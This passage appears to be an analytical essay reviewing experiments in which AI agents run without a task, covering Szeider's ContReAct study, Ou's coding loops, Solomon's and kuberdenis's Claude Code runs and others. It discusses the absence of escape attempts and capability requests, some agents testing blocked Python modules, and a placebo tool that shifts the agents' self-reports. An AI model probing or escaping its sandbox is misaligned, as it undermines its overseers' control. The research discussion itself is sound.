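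In some runs, which Szeider calls recursive conceptualization, the agent builds theories about its own nature. Opus-A went from the Ship of Theseus to Conway's Game of Life, which Claude agents with a computer have also chosen to program. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid follow simple rules and form complex patterns. Opus-A then took up Gödel's incompleteness theorems, about statements that a formal system can't prove, and later a theory of consciousness and the mathematics of chaos. It connected each subject to its own nature, concluding from chaos theory, for example, that "we feel free because we're too complex to predict ourselves".

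These patterns overlap. Szeider notes that Grok-C's project on emotions had philosophical undertones, while Gemini-A, which he placed among the philosophical runs, turned its ideas into a "Generative Hypertext Engine". When six models later sorted the transcripts into the three patterns, they agreed with the original labels in 97.6% of cases for production, 85.7% for recursive conceptualization, and only 45.8% for methodological self-inquiry, mostly because they confused it with recursive conceptualization. The evidence therefore supports the split between agents that built things and agents that studied themselves better than it supports dividing the second group. Under that two-way split, 11 of the 18 runs were mainly about the agent itself.

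Szeider also reports that a loop of reflection and planning appeared in all the runs, and suggests that it may be a fundamental way for such agents to stay coherent over time. A simpler explanation is that his scaffold passed each response on through a template for reflection and planning. The models still used the template very differently, with Sonnet writing an average of 35,800 characters of structured reflection per run and o3 about 500.

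### Does the model fix the pattern?

Szeider writes that GPT-5, o3 and Opus showed "absolute" or equal consistency, and calls this behavioural determinism. His design suits comparisons between models because they all had the same prompt, loop and tools.

The output limits ranged from 1,200 to 4,096 tokens, but these differences probably don't explain the main contrast. Although a low limit could discourage an agent from writing long programs, GPT-5 and Gemini both had 2,048 tokens, and GPT-5 produced projects in all three runs while Gemini produced none. Sonnet had the lowest limit and still wrote the most text, 82,900 characters per run, presumably because a cycle could contain several calls to the model.

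The temperature ranged from 0 to 0.2. At a temperature of 0, the program picks the most probable token each time, so three runs with the same prompt should come out nearly alike and provide little more evidence than one. GPT-5 ran at 0, so its three matching runs are weaker evidence. Grok also ran at 0, but its three runs followed three different patterns, apparently because of tiny numerical differences on the servers or different replies from the operator.

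Even if the runs were independent, three are very few. Suppose Opus turns to philosophy with probability $p$ in any given run. The probability that it does so three times out of three is $p^3$. The lower end of the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which this result would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^3 = 0.025, \qquad p = \sqrt[3]{0.025} \approx 0.29$$

Three matching runs are thus compatible with a model that shows the pattern only 29% of the time and with one that always shows it, so Szeider's results don't establish that the behavior is "deterministic".

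The evidence that the models differ is much stronger than the evidence for any one model's rate. Seven of the 18 runs were production runs, including all six from OpenAI's models. If seven runs were labelled as production at random, the chance of including all six of those would be about 1 in 2,650. But OpenAI's two models were chosen for this calculation because of their results, so a fairer figure is the chance of this happening for any two of the six models, which is about 1 in 177. OpenAI's models therefore very probably leaned towards projects in this scaffold.

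Opus's interest in its own nature also appeared in a different scaffold. Anthropic found that consciousness was the most common topic when Opus 4.1 talked to a copy of itself, with no cycles, notes or operator. However, both set-ups gave the model a situation that was easy to find philosophically interesting.

### How much the operator contributed

The operator's replies were meant to be minimal, but some of them set the subject of a run. When Gemini-B asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom", and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. The operator approved its definition and later supplied standard examples, adding that emergence in AI was controversial. The agent showed particular interest in the comparison between its own situation and consciousness arising from neurons. It later ran an experiment to test whether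 emergent behaviour had to be unpredictable. A reader who saw only that experiment could easily think the whole idea was Gemini's.

Gemini-B might have arrived at the topic anyway, since O3-B and Opus-A also took up emergence, and o3 sent only two messages across its three runs. But an operator's replies can still change how an agent pursues a common interest, as they did in Opus-A. The agent linked Gödel's theorems to its own self-reference, and when the operator challenged the connection, it admitted a "tendency toward aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and moved on to scientific theories. Near the end, it used game theory to describe its exchange with the operator and asked what the win condition was. The operator replied, "Not an infinite game since I'm mortal", which led the agent to the run's final insight, that being finite gives an interaction its meaning.

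The models that wrote to the operator most often, Sonnet, Opus and Gemini, had no production runs. This correlation is consistent with conversation making agents more philosophical, but it doesn't show causation, because philosophical agents may have more questions to ask.

An ablation with 18 further runs of the same six models, this time with the message tool disabled, gives better evidence. Methodological self-inquiry disappeared, and the runs that corresponded to the four earlier cases fell into one of the other two patterns. If the message tool made no difference, all four cases among the 36 runs would fall in the half with an operator about once in 19 tries. The result is suggestive rather than conclusive, especially because the label was hard to apply consistently. It is consistent with the transcript of Gemini-B, which consulted the operator about its definitions much as a researcher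 consults a colleague. The other two patterns, production and philosophy, continued without an operator, so they are better candidates for model tendencies.

### Other agents without a task

Szeider has published the code for ContReAct, but no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a larger study with a different scaffold, is also relevant to his claim about models. It tested ten models, most of them smaller than Szeider's, in folders of files. Some folders held the records of an invented public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing, and others were nearly empty. The agents could read and write files, execute restricted Python and end the run. They received one of three short prompts: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." or "You have no assigned task."

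Results varied more between models than between prompts. In the folders with records, the share of runs in which the agent made something or gave itself a task ranged from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B. The models ranked similarly in the nearly empty folders, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. This consistency is stronger evidence for model tendencies than three runs of each model could provide. The rates themselves could still differ between the two kinds of folder, as Claude Sonnet 4's did, at 10.7% in the nearly empty folders and 32.2% in those with records.

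Most of these agents did much less than Szeider's. Agents produced something or chose their own task in only 18.7% of the runs with records and 16.0% of the runs with nearly empty folders. When they had records to read, they mostly looked through the files repeatedly. Text classed as philosophical or about the process itself made up only 6.2% of all turns, including those from runs with an explicit task.

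Sonnet 4 took part in both studies. In Szeider's scaffold, it spent ten cycles on philosophy and experiments on itself, and sent the operator about eight messages per run. In the later study, when its folder contained records, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. The later scaffold let the agent finish and gave it something to read, while Szeider's prompt told it to explore and the program always started another cycle. The results show that Sonnet 4 doesn't always turn to introspection when it has no task, but they can't show which of these differences mattered most.

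The lack of an operator probably mattered too. In 32.4% of the runs with records, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one. Kozachek and Srivastava therefore counted such runs as inactive if the agent wrote nothing. With Szeider's message tool, the agent could have started a conversation by asking for an instruction.

An agent that repeats a task because it forgot doing it can also seem to prefer that task, if one looks only at the list of tasks it chose. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent with access to files that could choose its own tasks across several runs. It sometimes forgot to record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without the task, and then set itself the same task again. When its developers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together, its choices became more varied.

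### Swapping one model's history for another's

Szeider also ran an experiment that varied the model and the text separately. After cycle 10 of each run, he replaced the model with each of the six in turn. Each model received the whole history as if it were its own and was asked to rate its experience on a scale from 1 to 10. Level 1 means that there is nothing it is like to be the system, level 6 that experiences belong to a subject, and level 10 that the system has an inner life as rich as an adult human's. The prompt told the model to answer honestly and to choose the lower level when in doubt.

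Six models each rated all 18 histories, for a total of 108 ratings. Each cell of the table is the average over the three histories from one model.

| Whose history | GPT-5 rates | o3 rates | Grok rates | Opus rates | Gemini rates | Sonnet rates | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| o3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Grok | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
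| Opus | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Gemini | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Sonnet | 3.7 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

Grok shows the effect of the text most clearly. It rated itself at 1.0 after reading the history of its own runs and at 9.3 after reading Sonnet's, with no other change to the model. GPT-5's ratings changed much less and never averaged more than 3.7. Sonnet rated itself at 7.3 even after reading the history of GPT-5, which had rated itself at 1.0.

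The inherited history and the rating model have effects of similar size on the scores, though the model's is somewhat larger. Mean scores range from 2.5 to 7.1 across histories and from 1.6 to 6.9 across rating models. The rating model accounts for 49% of the variation among the 36 averages and the history for 29%. The remaining 22% comes from particular combinations, such as Grok with Sonnet's text, and from chance.

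Szeider treats the low agreement between raters, a correlation of 0.23, as a sign that the models have stable biases. The same table suggests that a claim about rich experience in an early cycle could steer later cycles, like the saved note about prime numbers in the invented scaffold. A model's three runs could then look consistent partly because they began similarly and each continued that way.

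Szeider had the new models give ratings but did not let them continue for another ten cycles, so the test does not show whether GPT-5 would have carried on with Opus's philosophy or returned to building things. The closest test of this is in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), which studied a simulated community of 50 agents. The researchers gave one agent the memory and conversation history of another but kept its persona prompt, the description of its character. Over the next 24 hours, the agent's behaviour followed the transplanted text. An agent that received the history of one that had fallen silent did nothing, whichever persona it had. This extends the point from ratings to actions, although the comparison involved only two agents and set the history against a persona rather than a different model.

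### Requests that no agent made

Szeider reports that none of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities, complained about their tools, tried to continue beyond the end of the session or objected to existing in cycles. He suggests that current models may represent freedom as exploration within limits. In his lecture, he quotes a similar remark, "My constraints are my nature," from Claude Haiku, which was not one of the six models.

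The lack of requests is informative because the agents had chances to make them. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini each averaged more than five messages per run, and could have used any of them to ask for a web browser. O3-B had particularly good reason to make a request because it wrote a program it could not run, but it worked through the code by reasoning instead. However, the prompt presented the set-up as complete and included an instruction to enjoy it, which may have made requests less likely. Zero requests in 18 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, using the same method as before and assuming that a request was equally likely in every run.

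The absence of escape attempts is much weaker evidence. The agents had no way to try, because none of their commands gave them access to the computer's files or network. They could have written about escaping and apparently did not, but that doesn't show what they would do with a real opportunity.

Kozachek and Srivastava gave their agents a little more freedom and did record some tests of the limits, mostly reasoning about Python modules that the scaffold had blocked. Such tests averaged 0.87 turns per run in the nearly empty folders and 0.34 in those with records. Apertus-8B averaged 2.15 in the nearly empty folders and GPT-4.1-mini none. So the amount of testing depended on the model and on whether the agent had anything else to do. Few of these cases were attempts to escape, so they don't contradict Szeider's result, but they show that an agent's restraint means little unless the scaffold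 contains a boundary the agent can test.

### A placebo tool and agents' accounts of themselves

In free-time transcripts, agents often explain why they did something. Gemini-B, for instance, said its prediction failed because it had "felt a strong internal pull" to return to its core identity. But an agent may also read its notes because that is an ordinary first step in a new cycle, so the transcript alone can't show whether Gemini-B's explanation is correct.

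Szeider (2026) tested how far such reports depend on the scaffold's wording in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*. He built on the ContReAct architecture but gave the agents an impossible task. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new requirement. With every tool call, the model also had to describe its state in a few words and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

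Half of the 80 main runs included a tool that supposedly reset the agent's internal state. Its description recommended it for "elevated processing strain", but using it only added a message to the context saying that the system was back to baseline. The other runs had a neutral tool that reported that all services were running normally. No agent completed the task.

After using the supposed reset, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. The drop was 1.52 for Gemini, 1.48 for Opus, 1.38 for Grok and 0.38 for GPT-5.1, which had reported little distress beforehand. After the neutral tool, ratings fell by 0.57 points for Grok, 0.30 for Gemini and 0.08 for GPT-5.1, and did not change for Opus. In one typical case, Opus went from "frustrated" (5) to "cautiously optimistic" (3), although its task was still as hopeless as before.

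These drops could partly reflect when the agents used the tool. They were instructed in its description to use it under strain, and ratings tend to fall after a peak anyway. Comparing whole runs avoids this problem. Between the first ten calls and those after the fortieth, Grok's rating rose by 2.78 points with the neutral tool but only 1.26 with the supposed reset, and Opus's rose by 1.60 and 0.65, respectively. Gemini's rose by nearly the same amount with both tools (0.75 and 0.62).

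Szeider then tested the tool's description and reply separately. With the original description and a plainer reply, the average drop was 1.29 points, about as large as with both originals. The original reply with a plainer description had no effect on GPT-5.1, smaller effects on Opus and Grok, and just as large an effect on Gemini. The plainer texts still mentioned a reset, so the test did not perfectly separate the two, but it does show that the wording of a tool's description can shift what an agent reports about itself. When Kellogg added "Be careful!" to a tool, it had a comparable effect on what some models did.

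An explicit warning didn't reliably help. When the prompt told the agents that such language was cosmetic and to report only on the outcome of the task, Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after a reset. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

The models may have written whatever fitted the story of a reset, without any change inside them. Or the description may have changed how they processed the task, and they reported that change accurately, much as a patient can feel real relief after a sugar pill. Szeider's data are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the models' reports reflect the scaffold's wording rather than progress on the task.

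The experiment applies to free time only with some caution, because it measured reported distress rather than motives and required the agents to give a rating with every call. Szeider leaves open whether spontaneous remarks behave the same way. But the ContReAct prompt also used suggestive language about private notes, exploration and enjoyment, and Gemini-B had spent eight cycles building a story about its identity before citing that identity to explain its action. An agent's statement that it felt drawn to a subject is therefore poor evidence that it would choose the subject under a different prompt.

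## Agents alone with a computer

Szeider's O3-B wrote a program it could not run. An agent with a terminal can run its program, read the error messages and fix the errors. Its files also stay on the disk after a context reset, so it can continue its work in the next session. Four projects gave agents such a computer and let them set their own goals. The agents wrote software in all four, but the kind of software varied widely.

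### From four roles to a single agent

*Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes experiments that began as an attempt to build agents that could develop software by themselves. Ou, a software engineer who also researches human-AI interaction, first built a system called Wallfacer, which had four main roles. A Strategist proposed goals, an Executor wrote the code, a Tester checked it, and a Documenter recorded what the others had done. He let it run for a week. The agents kept working, but their changes shrank to things like renaming a variable or fixing a case that would never occur. The Strategist never proposed a change to the overall design, such as moving the program from a local machine to the cloud.

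Ou then began to remove roles. With only the Strategist and the Executor left, the program grew to sixty or seventy thousand lines over about 500 iterations. The Strategist judged it "massive" and ordered a refactor, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The Executor could not handle so much code at once, and the application stopped working. Later iterations repaired it, though many hidden faults remained.

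Finally, Ou removed the goal and gave the agent a clean computer with a single instruction, to decide for itself what to do. The agent set a goal, carried it out and restarted, then looked at what the previous round had left behind and set the next goal. Claude and Codex, which Ou describes as OpenAI's model, each went through 42 rounds.

Ou did this both with one agent and with two roles, in a scaffold he named Ralph, probably after the "Ralph Wiggum" technique. According to PyPI's *Stop stressing over not having an agent running. Ralph is always running*, each pass of such a loop starts with a fresh context, and only the code, its recorded changes and a plan file carry over. Ou gives one set of results for both versions, which suggests that the choice of project did not depend on whether one agent or two did the work, but he publishes no separate figures.

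### The Game of Life and the to-do app

Claude built Conway's Game of Life and Codex built a to-do app. Ou restarted the experiment several times, each time with a new machine and context, and reports that both themes stayed the same while details changed, such as whether Claude wrote in Python, C or Go.

The British mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* describes it as a zero-player game, because a person only sets up the starting pattern and the rules determine everything that follows. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. Let $s_t$ be 1 if a cell is alive at step $t$ and 0 if it is dead, and let $n$ be the number of its neighbours that are alive. Then

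$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n = 3, \text{ or if } s_t = 1 \text{ and } n = 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a row of three live cells on an otherwise dead grid, the two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below it each have three live neighbours and come alive, so the row turns into a column, and one step later it is a row again. The glider, a pattern of five cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The game is also Turing complete, meaning that with a suitable starting pattern it can perform any computation that a computer can.

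A basic version takes a few dozen lines of code and can always be extended. Ou's Claude agent added visualizations, more rules and new mechanisms.

A to-do app lets users enter tasks, tick them off and delete them. Programming tutorials often use it as a first exercise because it is small but has the main parts of a web application. Codex immediately split its to-do app into a front end, which runs in the browser, and a back end, which runs on a server. It used Vue.js, a toolkit for web interfaces, for the front end and the language Go for the back end. A professional web application might be built this way, but the design is much more complex than a task list needs.

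Ou explains the results through the models' priors, or what each is most likely to produce when the context gives little guidance. He suggests that Codex's prior favors whatever is most common in its training data. Life is a less common exercise, so he thinks Claude's training may have given it a preference for recursive, emergent or self-referential things. He connects this to autopoiesis, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for systems that continuously produce and maintain themselves, whereas a to-do app exists for its users.

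The general idea of a prior is reasonable, but the contrast between the two models depends on how common the programs are, which Ou did not measure. *Game of Life*, an essay on the website Todepond, describes Life as one of the more popular programs for beginners in creative coding and a former classic interview question. Claude may also have picked a stock exercise, from a more playful branch of programming.

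### What the restarts establish

The 42 iterations are weak evidence of how strong Claude's preference was, because the agent had a real choice of theme only once per restart. After the first iteration, the folder already contained a Game of Life, and the loop based each new goal on what was there. Ou writes that Claude kept returning to the simulation "as if drawn by some inner gravity", but the files alone could explain this.

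Ou doesn't give the number of restarts, which affects how strong the evidence is. By the method used above for Szeider's three matching runs, five restarts with the same theme would be compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, ten with 69% and twenty with 83%. Fewer runs are needed to show that Claude and Codex differed from each other. If each had been restarted five times, and five Games of Life and five to-do apps had been assigned to the ten runs at random, one model would have got all the Games of Life and the other all the to-do apps about once in 126 tries. If Ou's description is accurate, the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

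Even a perfectly stable choice could come from a mild preference. Ou did not systematically control the temperature, and a low temperature favours whatever is already most likely. If a model gives option $i$ a probability of $p_i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model chooses among eight project ideas, with a 30% probability for Life and 10% for each of the other seven. At a temperature of 1, it builds Life in 30% of restarts. The share rises to 56% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.2. Real models settle on a project over many words rather than in one draw, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

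The post doesn't include tallies, the exact wording of the instruction or the model versions. Ou links to one code repository each for the unguided Claude agent, Codex and a later Claude agent with a guideline, and invites readers to examine the commit histories, the records of every saved change. A commit history can show how a program grew, but not how many restarts there were or whether any of them turned out differently.

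### Was it the model, the coding tool or the prompt?

Ou treats the two choices as a difference between models, but he probably changed the scaffold too. His post does not name the coding tools, but Codex is also the name of OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic has its own, Claude Code, so each model very likely ran in its own vendor's tool. Each vendor writes its tool's system prompt and commands.

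How much the scaffold matters is uncertain. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026), a study of agents that write code for hardware design, says that the system prompt and the selection of tools often affect performance more than model size. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes the model as the biggest contributor. Both studies are about performance, and the scaffold could affect an agent's choice of project more or less than it affects performance. Running each model in the other vendor's tool, or both in a neutral one, would separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

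In *Inverting the user/agent relationship*, Solomon (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in another scaffold, Claude Code, in a folder that contained only a file named CLAUDE.md. Claude Code reads this file as standing instructions, and Solomon had written it so that the model would act as the user and he would act as the agent. He typed "Hi". The agent listed the files, called the nearly empty folder "a fresh start" and proposed a website for experimenting with cellular automata, a family of grid simulations. It built one of these, Conway's Game of Life, first.

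Solomon presents this single transcript as an example of the "beautiful and incredible results" he sometimes gets, so he may have left out duller ones. It still matches Ou's result, which came from a different prompt. Szeider's Opus-A, which had neither a computer nor a vendor's coding tool, also took up the Game of Life, as a subject for philosophy. The three cases suggest that an interest in Life and emergence comes from Claude models and not just from Claude Code.

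In Solomon's transcript, the agent explained its choice by writing that it found cellular automata "genuinely fascinating", and it added a code comment about the irony of an AI building a simulation of life. But the instructions had given it the role of someone with wishes of its own, which invites such statements. When Solomon offered it tools to see the page it had built, it declined and said it would rather rely on his descriptions. This fits Szeider's observation that none of his agents asked for more capabilities.

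A third experiment shows how easily the theme can change. In *Clopus-01*, kuberdenis also used Claude Code with Opus 4.5, this time on a new Linux server with full permissions. He asked the model to set up a live stream on a public website and to control a second "child" Claude there, which it would "command to do whatever it wants". Over eight to ten hours, the pair put about 37 projects online, and kuberdenis mentions no Game of Life among them.

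The first project was a dashboard showing the server's processor load, memory, disk space, uptime and network traffic. A home page for the projects, an activity log and a simple memory system came next, then a page that counted current visitors. Later projects included a gallery where people could vote on pictures made of text characters, a guestbook, haiku, a trivia game and a time capsule. kuberdenis noticed that the projects moved from monitoring to entertainment, then to art or philosophy, then to a new home page, and that this sequence repeated three times.

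All of this fits the prompt closely, since a server has a processor load and a disk to monitor, and a live stream has an audience to count and entertain. Ou's and Solomon's agents had no such audience, apart from Solomon himself, and their work was about a simulation. The runs by kuberdenis and Solomon used the same model and coding tool, so the differences in what the agents built must come from the instructions, the setting, the second Claude or chance.

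The loop also accounted for some of the child's persistence. Every five minutes, a timer checked whether the child was idle and, if so, sent it the word "CONTINUE". The child wrote at one point that it still wanted to show what it had built, and that "The wanting is part of the loop." The controlling Claude took this as a sign that the loop had become its own motivation. But the timer would have prompted the child no matter what it wrote, so the long run of projects doesn't show that it wanted anything.

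### How the code broke down

After 42 iterations, both of Ou's agents had produced programs that they could hardly maintain. Bugs had piled up and there was almost no documentation. Claude had put everything into a single file of tens of thousands of lines. Codex had instead introduced many parts early on, and they depended on each other in ways that were hard to follow.

Ou sees signs of each model's prior even in these failures. The prior may explain the form they take, but the breakdown itself probably has more to do with the scaffold. A file of 20,000 lines means that the agent added an average of about 480 lines per iteration. At roughly ten tokens a line, the file would contain 200,000 tokens, more than many models can read at once. An agent that restarts every round then has to work on a program it can only see in part, and adding a feature is easier than reorganising the old ones.

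Ou's earlier runs support the same conclusion. The two-role system had a Strategist to set goals but no Tester or Documenter, and it broke down during its refactor. Wallfacer had both roles and kept working, though its changes became trivial. Ou removed the roles that check and document the code before he removed the goal, so he can't attribute the collapse to the missing goal.

Length alone doesn't explain it either. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, GPT-5.3-Codex received an empty repository and a single job, to build a design tool. It worked for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines. OpenAI reports that it did well on the aspects that matter for long tasks, though OpenAI is describing its own product. Having a specific tool to build may have helped by giving the agent a reason to leave features out. But the run also had no restarts, and Ou doesn't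 say which version of Codex he used, so the assignment is only one possible reason for the better result.

### A guideline to spend 80% on existing work

Ou then gave Claude a little direction, asking it to spend roughly 80% of its effort on exploitation (consolidating and improving what exists) and 20% on exploration (trying something new). He took these terms from the organisation theorist James March, who argued that mature organisations drift towards exploitation because its rewards are easier to predict and measure. Ou compared this agent with one that had no guideline but started from the same point and ran for the same number of rounds.

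The agent worked on the same theme with and without the guideline. Without it, the agent kept adding shallow features to its life simulator, such as another display mode, another way to interact or a panel of statistics. When given the guideline, it went deeper into the mathematics, moving from Conway's rules to more complex automata and beginning to explore simulations in continuous space, which have no grid of separate cells.

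The theme stayed stable partly because of how the comparison was designed. An agent that spends 80% of its effort on existing work will rarely abandon it, and Ou doesn't say whether the shared starting point was an empty machine or an existing simulator. The change from breadth to depth is more informative. If it holds up in further runs, it shows that one sentence about how to work can change the character of a project without mentioning its subject. Ou doesn't say how many runs of each kind he compared.

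He concludes that agents need a rhythm of exploration and consolidation more than they need structure. But he gave Claude a ratio, and an agent that restarts each round can't easily keep to one. If the comparison also lasted 42 iterations, about eight should have been exploratory, and the agent would have needed to keep count in a file or work it out from the commit history. A simpler explanation is that the guideline made the agent look at the existing program before adding to it. A version without numbers, such as "improve what is there before adding anything", would help distinguish these explanations.

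Depth is also possible without the guideline. Solomon's agent first added a menu of other rules for the automaton. A common notation lists the numbers of live neighbours that bring a dead cell to life and those that let a live cell survive, so that Conway's game is B3/S23. A variant named HighLife, B36/S23, also brings a cell to life when it has six live neighbours, and this produces patterns that copy themselves. A cell can have anywhere from zero to eight live neighbours, so there are nine numbers that a rule can include or omit for birth and nine for survival:

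$$2^9 \times 2^9 = 262{,}144$$

The agent then built a tool that generates random rules from this set, runs each for a hundred steps and classifies what happens. Ou saw this sort of mathematical progression only with his guideline. Solomon gave no such guideline, but he answered after every step and asked the agent what it wanted, which may have had a similar effect. The subject itself may also encourage this progression. Ou mentions that Claude expanded the set of rules in the unguided runs too, so his two agents may have differed less than he suggests.

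### A loop with a step for choosing tasks

Ou instructed the agents to decide what to do. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool made that decision a separate step of the loop in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, the 2025 workshop paper whose agent sometimes repeated tasks it had failed to record. They used Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They ran it with smolagents, a software library for building agents, in a ReAct loop where the model acts by writing code.

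A run goes as follows:

1. The program reads any message or feedback from a user.
2. It asks the model to generate a task, taking its long-term memory into account, and to write the task between two markers so that the program can find it.
3. The model plans, writes code and reads the results until it has finished the task.
4. The agent stores a summary of the run in a file, which is its long-term memory. The program then clears the messages of that run from the context, but any files the agent has written stay in the folder.

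The agent can list, read and write files. The system prompt encourages it to be curious, to explore and summarise the files around it, and to record its progress. If the user supplies a task, the agent may refine or replace it. If there is none, the agent is told to propose one. Because the context can become long and confusing, the program inserts short reminders such as "Now generate the task, as described previously".

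The second step guarantees that tasks appear, because the program prompts the model for a task and passes on whatever it writes between the markers as the thing to do. A model with no inclination to start anything produces a task just as reliably as one that would have started a project unprompted. The agent therefore set itself tasks because of the scaffold. This behavior would be evidence about the model only if the agent could leave the space between the markers empty and go on to something else, or stop.

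Kozachek and Srivastava's agents had no such step. They could run Python, but most of their runs in nearly empty folders ended without a product or a self-chosen task. An empty folder and a way to run code are thus not enough to make most models start a project. Ou's Strategist and the instruction to his single agent both served the same purpose as the task step, since they required a goal in every round.

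The scaffold did not determine the tasks, so the choice of tasks is more informative about the model. Over several runs without a user, Qwen3-4B chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a converter between Celsius and Fahrenheit, programs that check for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several that check for perfect numbers or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in training data. They report their results as qualitative observations, without counts.

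The agent's choice of tasks was also very sensitive to the prompt. It did not list or read any files unless the prompt encouraged it to explore, and then it often got stuck in a loop, rereading the same files. Someone who saw only one version might have described the model as incurious or obsessive, though the prompts differed by a single instruction. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next task sensibly, but it didn't save the request to its memory file, so the effect soon disappeared.

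Nachkov and colleagues also tested whether the agent could recognise itself. It ran in the folder that held its own source code, and it answered questions about that code well when they were about some other agent. Asked which prompt template "the agent" used, it listed the files, opened the main program and found the template. Asked to find the program that models an agent and predict the user's next query, it found the list of queries in the code and gave the right one. It failed when the questions were about itself, and apparently did not connect the code with its own situation.

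This suggests another reason Szeider's agents so often focused on their own nature. His prompt described their existence in the second person, with phrases like "You exist in cycles". Qwen3-4B had much more detailed information about itself, but in program files, and none of the self-chosen tasks in the paper is about the agent. The models differ greatly in size, so the wording may be only part of the explanation. A fair test would give a larger model its own source code and no description of its existence.

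### What an empty folder suggests

The table compares the runs in this section that had no assigned project.

| Run | Model | Instruction | What the agent built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ou | Claude | Decide what to do | Game of Life |
| Ou | Codex | Decide what to do | To-do app |
| Solomon | Claude Opus 4.5 | Take over the user's role | Game of Life, then a tool for exploring its rules |
| kuberdenis | Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 | Do whatever it wants on a live stream | Dashboards, visitor pages, games and art |
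| *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* | Qwen3-4B | Propose a task and be curious | Calculator, converter and number checkers |

Every agent produced software. Even the haiku in kuberdenis's experiment went onto a web page that the child Claude had programmed. One reason is that coding tools are designed for programming tasks. *Agentic Much?* defines a coding agent partly by its aim of completing a given goal. According to *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), such an agent builds its context from a system prompt, a task description and its memory, and its typical tools edit files, run tests and apply patches. If a researcher leaves out the task, the rest of the context still describes a programmer at work, and the model has to infer what the programmer is working on.

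An empty folder narrows the guess further because it contains no data to analyse, text to edit or program to repair. The agent needs a project it can start from nothing, such as Life, a to-do app or a prime number checker. These projects are small and familiar, need no outside information, and can be tested quickly. A model trained on many programming tutorials has also often seen a new folder paired with a first exercise.

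Ou makes much the same point about his own experiment. He says that a computer with a terminal strongly suggests writing code, and that his set-up left no room for an agent to write an essay, compose music or do nothing. He expects very different results from agents given a canvas or a robot with sensors. People have since had coding assistants control a body in a simulated world.

Access to a computer can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 and o3 also turned to building things in Szeider's scaffold, which had no computer, and GPT-OSS often wrote about programming when given only a fragment of text to continue. These models seem to have the habit already, and a terminal lets them act on it. Opus 4.1, by contrast, spent all three of its runs in Szeider's scaffold on its own nature, while the Claude agents with a computer wrote programs every time. With a computer, Claude may have turned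 an existing interest in emergence into software about emergence.

How the loop carries work forward affects whether the result is one large program or many small ones. Ou's agents found the previous round's code in the folder and based their next goal on it, so a single theme lasted for 42 iterations. Qwen3-4B had to propose a new task in every run, and its memory file served mainly as a record of what not to repeat. Its tasks were most varied when that file listed the earlier ones with their outcomes. Model size probably contributed as well, because a four-billion-parameter model would struggle to maintain a program as large as the one Claude wrote. But each loop would tend to produce the pattern observed, so neither Claude's continued work on one project nor Qwen's frequent new ones are good evidence of how long the model itself would stay with a subject.

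## Agents in a simulated world

Ou's agents had a terminal and an empty folder, and he expected an agent with a canvas or a robot to produce very different results. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a body on a simulated island and left it there for 30 hours without a task. The agent still had a terminal and wrote programs, but it used many of them to move blocks around. The MIT researchers named the agent Eko and concluded that its behaviour had the outward signs of play. They published their prompts, repeated the experiment with a shorter prompt and with other models, and edited the agents' memories to see what changed, so readers can trace much of what the scaffold contributed.

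### A body, an island and an hourly reset

Eko is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, with a program that keeps the agent going, a body and a long-term memory added. Thirteen copies each had their own island. The island is about 110 metres across and has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the highest of which is a column named the Spire. Anything that falls into the surrounding ocean is gone until the next reset. New cubes appear when the rock lands hard enough, which is the one surprise the researchers hid for the agents to find.

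The agent never sees a picture. It receives a text with the name, position, size and colour of every object, and it has six commands: move to a position, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. Each hour of a run went as follows:

1. The program restored the island to its original state, started a fresh context and sent the message "Begin".
2. The agent read its instructions and its notes from earlier hours, then acted on the island.
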